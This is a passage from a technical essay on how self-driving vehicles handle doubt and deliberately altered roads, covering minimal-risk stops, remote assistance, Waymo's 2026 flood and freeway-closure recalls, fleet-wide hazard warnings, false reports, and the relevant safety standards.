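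The vehicle can also widen its margins. Keeping more distance from the car in front rarely does harm, but requiring more clearance at the sides can leave no permitted path on a narrow road, as with Apollo and the boxes.

If the doubt remains, the vehicle should look for another route, which may mean backing out the way it came. If there isn't one, it should seek a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping in a safe place. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives. A car that stops in a live freeway lane may avoid a hole but get hit from behind. The vehicle also has to choose where to stop using the same sensors and map that are now in doubt.

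Stopping is worse when many vehicles do it at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a 2025 power outage in San Francisco made Waymo cars stop in the middle of the street. In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city.

The vehicle can then call a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle does the driving. The assistant sees much the same images as the vehicle and can't judge from them how deep brown water is. Assistants are most useful when they have information the vehicle lacks, such as a list of planned road closures. Their advice should not make the vehicle ignore an obstacle its own sensors have found.

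Assistants are also a limited resource. If N vehicles call at once, each call takes s minutes and m assistants are on duty, the last vehicle gets its answer after about

$$T = \frac{N s}{m}$$

minutes. With 500 vehicles, two-minute calls and 30 assistants, that is 33 minutes. An operator who plans only for the average hour will have too few people during a blackout or a coordinated protest.

A stopped car needs an equally clear rule for when to start again. One of Waymo's two recalls in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer.

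### How an opponent can use the stop

Every rule that stops a car on doubt also gives an opponent a way to stop it. Suppose that driving into a real hazard costs H, a needless stop costs S, and the vehicle estimates the probability of a hazard as p. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{S}{S+H}$$

If the crash is 1,000 times as bad as the stop, the vehicle should stop whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. This threshold is sensible for accidental hazards, because harmless oddities appear only at their natural rate. But an opponent can create them at will, and can stop the vehicle by raising its estimate of p just above 0.1%.

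Raising the threshold would frustrate the opponent, but it would also send more cars into real floods. It is usually better to leave the threshold where it is and reduce S by making stops shorter and choosing better places for them. The entries below are design suggestions.

| What the vehicle doubts | Cautious response | How someone could abuse it | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of water on the road | Stop short and turn back | Wet a stretch of road | Send other cars round it until someone checks the depth |
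| Whether a lane is closed | Treat it as closed and leave at the first safe gap | Set out a few cones | Compare with planned works; ask an assistant |
| Lane lines that conflict with the map | Slow down and look for other evidence | Paint a line | Inspect the road the same day |
| Cones around a stopped car | Stay put and call for help | Do it to many cars | Let an assistant approve a slow exit once nobody is close |

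The measure in the last row carries some risk, since a car that can push past a cone may push past one that a road worker placed. An operator could allow pushing only where the cones appeared after the car had stopped, because the car then has a recording of who placed them and how.

### The flood recall

A company can recall robotaxis by updating their software or limiting where they drive, without bringing them to a garage. Waymo's May recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

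Detection therefore worked well enough to raise a doubt, but the planner wrongly continued. The filing doesn't explain why, because its entry for the cause is blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted its operations as an interim remedy. It introduced weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. A permanent remedy was still in development.

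On 20 May, another empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo said the storm had outpaced its safeguards, as reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other triggers took effect. According to AccuWeather, a Waymo carrying a journalist drove through flooded roads several times that day before stranding her. Waymo then paused service in six cities.

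The repeat shows that weather limits protect a car only if the warning arrives before the water. It provides little evidence about how a corrected planner would perform, because Waymo had not yet finished one. Human drivers also did badly in the same storm, which completely submerged several ordinary vehicles. Forecasts give no warning of a burst water main or a deliberately blocked drain, so in those cases the car has to make the right decision when it reaches the water.

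San Francisco had similar trouble in November, when several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Waymo paused service in the city, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Days later, it paused rides across the Bay Area before the next storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing service when a storm is forecast is a hard rule to abuse, because an opponent can't easily fake a regional forecast, but it is also about the most expensive way to avoid flooded streets.

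### Closed freeway lanes, twice

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it in July, lists 13 cases of vehicles entering freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they had failed to recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve its awareness of closures and response to them.

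On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger remembered construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

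In the Phoenix cases, both detection and operations failed. The works were planned, so a current list of closures could have kept the cars away. In the Bay Area, detection, decision-making or both failed.

Waymo's June remedy covered all three. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

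In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall documents (NHTSA number 26E086) list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every city that day. It was still working on a remedy at the time of the recall.

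Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, which doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and made the wrong decision. The operational measures did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes.

The repeat proves that the June remedy was insufficient, though it may have helped. The filings list 13 entries into closures over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, but these counts aren't directly comparable because the fleet had grown by autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The June filing also doesn't give the number of closures that cars handled correctly, so an outsider can't calculate a failure rate. If cars had entered one closure in 200 before the fix, they would need to handle about 600 in a row correctly to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen, and about 6,000 in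 a row to show that it had fallen tenfold.

The remedies may also have been too specific to the previous incidents. Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The June improvement would not have applied if there were no roadworks there.

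Waymo's late 2025 update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights may also have fallen short. NHTSA is investigating whether it failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### Warning the rest of the fleet

Of the 24 freeway entries, 18 happened on four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. One would expect such clusters when cars that run the same software meet the same closure.

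Waymo could have avoided at most 14 of the entries by closing a place after the first car's report. This figure assumes that each day's entries were at a single place and that the closure came in time, but the Phoenix cars may have entered different zones, and two cars can arrive together. A delay in sending the closure exposes more cars to the hazard. If 12 of the operator's cars pass a place every hour and a closure takes ten minutes to reach them, about two more will drive into the hazard first.

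A car that has misread the road often doesn't detect the error, so the operator can't rely on the cars to report a problem. It should also look for places where hard braking, sideways drift or calls for assistance are unusually common. Suppose cars brake needlessly once in 10,000 passes, and one spot has three such events in 100 passes. The chance of three or more in 100 passes at a given spot is about one in six million, so even across a million spots, such a cluster will probably not arise by chance.

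The operator should then close the place to its own vehicles for a limited time and send someone to inspect it. Inspectors need to see the road at the same hour and in the same weather as the failure, since a shadow or reflection may appear only in those conditions. They should photograph and measure any suspicious marking before anyone removes it, because a covert patch looks like an ordinary repair and may be the only evidence of an attack.

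The road authority owns the surface, so it is normally responsible for the repair. A half-removed line can still mislead a lane detector, so a supervised car should drive the stretch several times before the operator reopens it. Other manufacturers need a warning too, since patches computed for one version of a lane detector often worked on others. The authority can tell every operator the location but share the exact pattern only with the teams that have to fix the software.

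### False reports

A reporting system like this lets an opponent close a street without going near it. The opponent's main aim may be to force a detour. The thief in the threat model, for example, would gain from a report that sends every delivery robot down the same quiet alley.

Digital signatures can prove that a report came from a particular vehicle, and attached sensor data lets others check the report, but neither proves that the scene wasn't staged. Three needless stops at one spot are unlikely to be chance, but an opponent could cause all three with a cardboard box, so they are weak evidence wherever an opponent may be active.

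The operator should check reports from the public before closing a road, unless the delay could endanger someone. Unconfirmed closures should expire after about an hour, and the operator should limit how many streets one unconfirmed source can close. A false all-clear is more dangerous than a false alarm, so reopening a road should require stronger evidence than closing it, such as an inspection or a pass by a supervised car.

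### What the standards ask for

An assessor can't drive every road, so they rely on a safety argument, or safety case. This document breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Several standards address what it should contain.

| Standard or rule | Main subject | How altered ground fits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards when nothing has broken but the system senses or decides badly | Covers floods, worn lines and shadows; excludes cybersecurity threats |
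| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronics throughout its life | Its method of rating attacks could apply to a patch, although the attacker never touches the electronics |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | An audited system for managing cyber risks, with a list of threats | The list includes false satellite signals and interference with sensors, but mostly concerns servers, communications and data |
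| UL 4600 | A safety case for vehicles that drive themselves | Broad enough for both accidents and attacks |
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring in use | A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk |

None of the five focuses on roads that someone has altered to mislead a vehicle. The first two cover a computed patch especially poorly, because no part has failed and nobody has broken into the software. The safety team can treat the patch as a security matter while the security team treats it as a perception problem, so neither tests it.

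The newest rules could close this gap in practice. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and one of the texts is to become UN Regulation No. 185. Under the companion global regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a comprehensive safety case, and monitor and report how vehicles perform after launch. A June proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs also covers how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures, including its fallback and redundancy.

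Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while the expected date in WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) was about a month after adoption. January is more likely for the UN Regulation, because it was still a draft on 30 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026). China is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that build on the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

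The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, WAM reports. On altered ground, whether a system passes depends heavily on how the assessor applies that standard. The Atlanta storm caught human drivers too, so a robotaxi that got stuck there may not have done much worse than they did. But people drive over a dirty road patch without trouble, so a car that follows one into the next lane does clearly worse. An average over millions of ordinary miles would hide that failure, so the assessor should compare the system with human drivers separately on each kind of surface.

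### What an assessor should demand

The safety argument should cover accidental hazards and deliberate attacks together, because the same surface can be either. In particular, an assessor should ask for:

- the measured failure rate for each entry in the threat model, with what the testers knew about the software and how they searched for failures
- the longest time that one person can hold a vehicle in place, and how many vehicles a small group can hold at once
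- tests of each remedy on variations of the original incident, with the number of encounters as well as the number of failures
- a trial in which a separate team sends false reports and false all-clears to the fleet
- a written limit on repeat failures, above which the operator must suspend the affected kind of driving.

The operator should set that last limit before it deploys a remedy, while it has no service to protect. With a limit of one repeat, Waymo would have suspended freeway driving after the second of the eleven autumn entries instead of the last.
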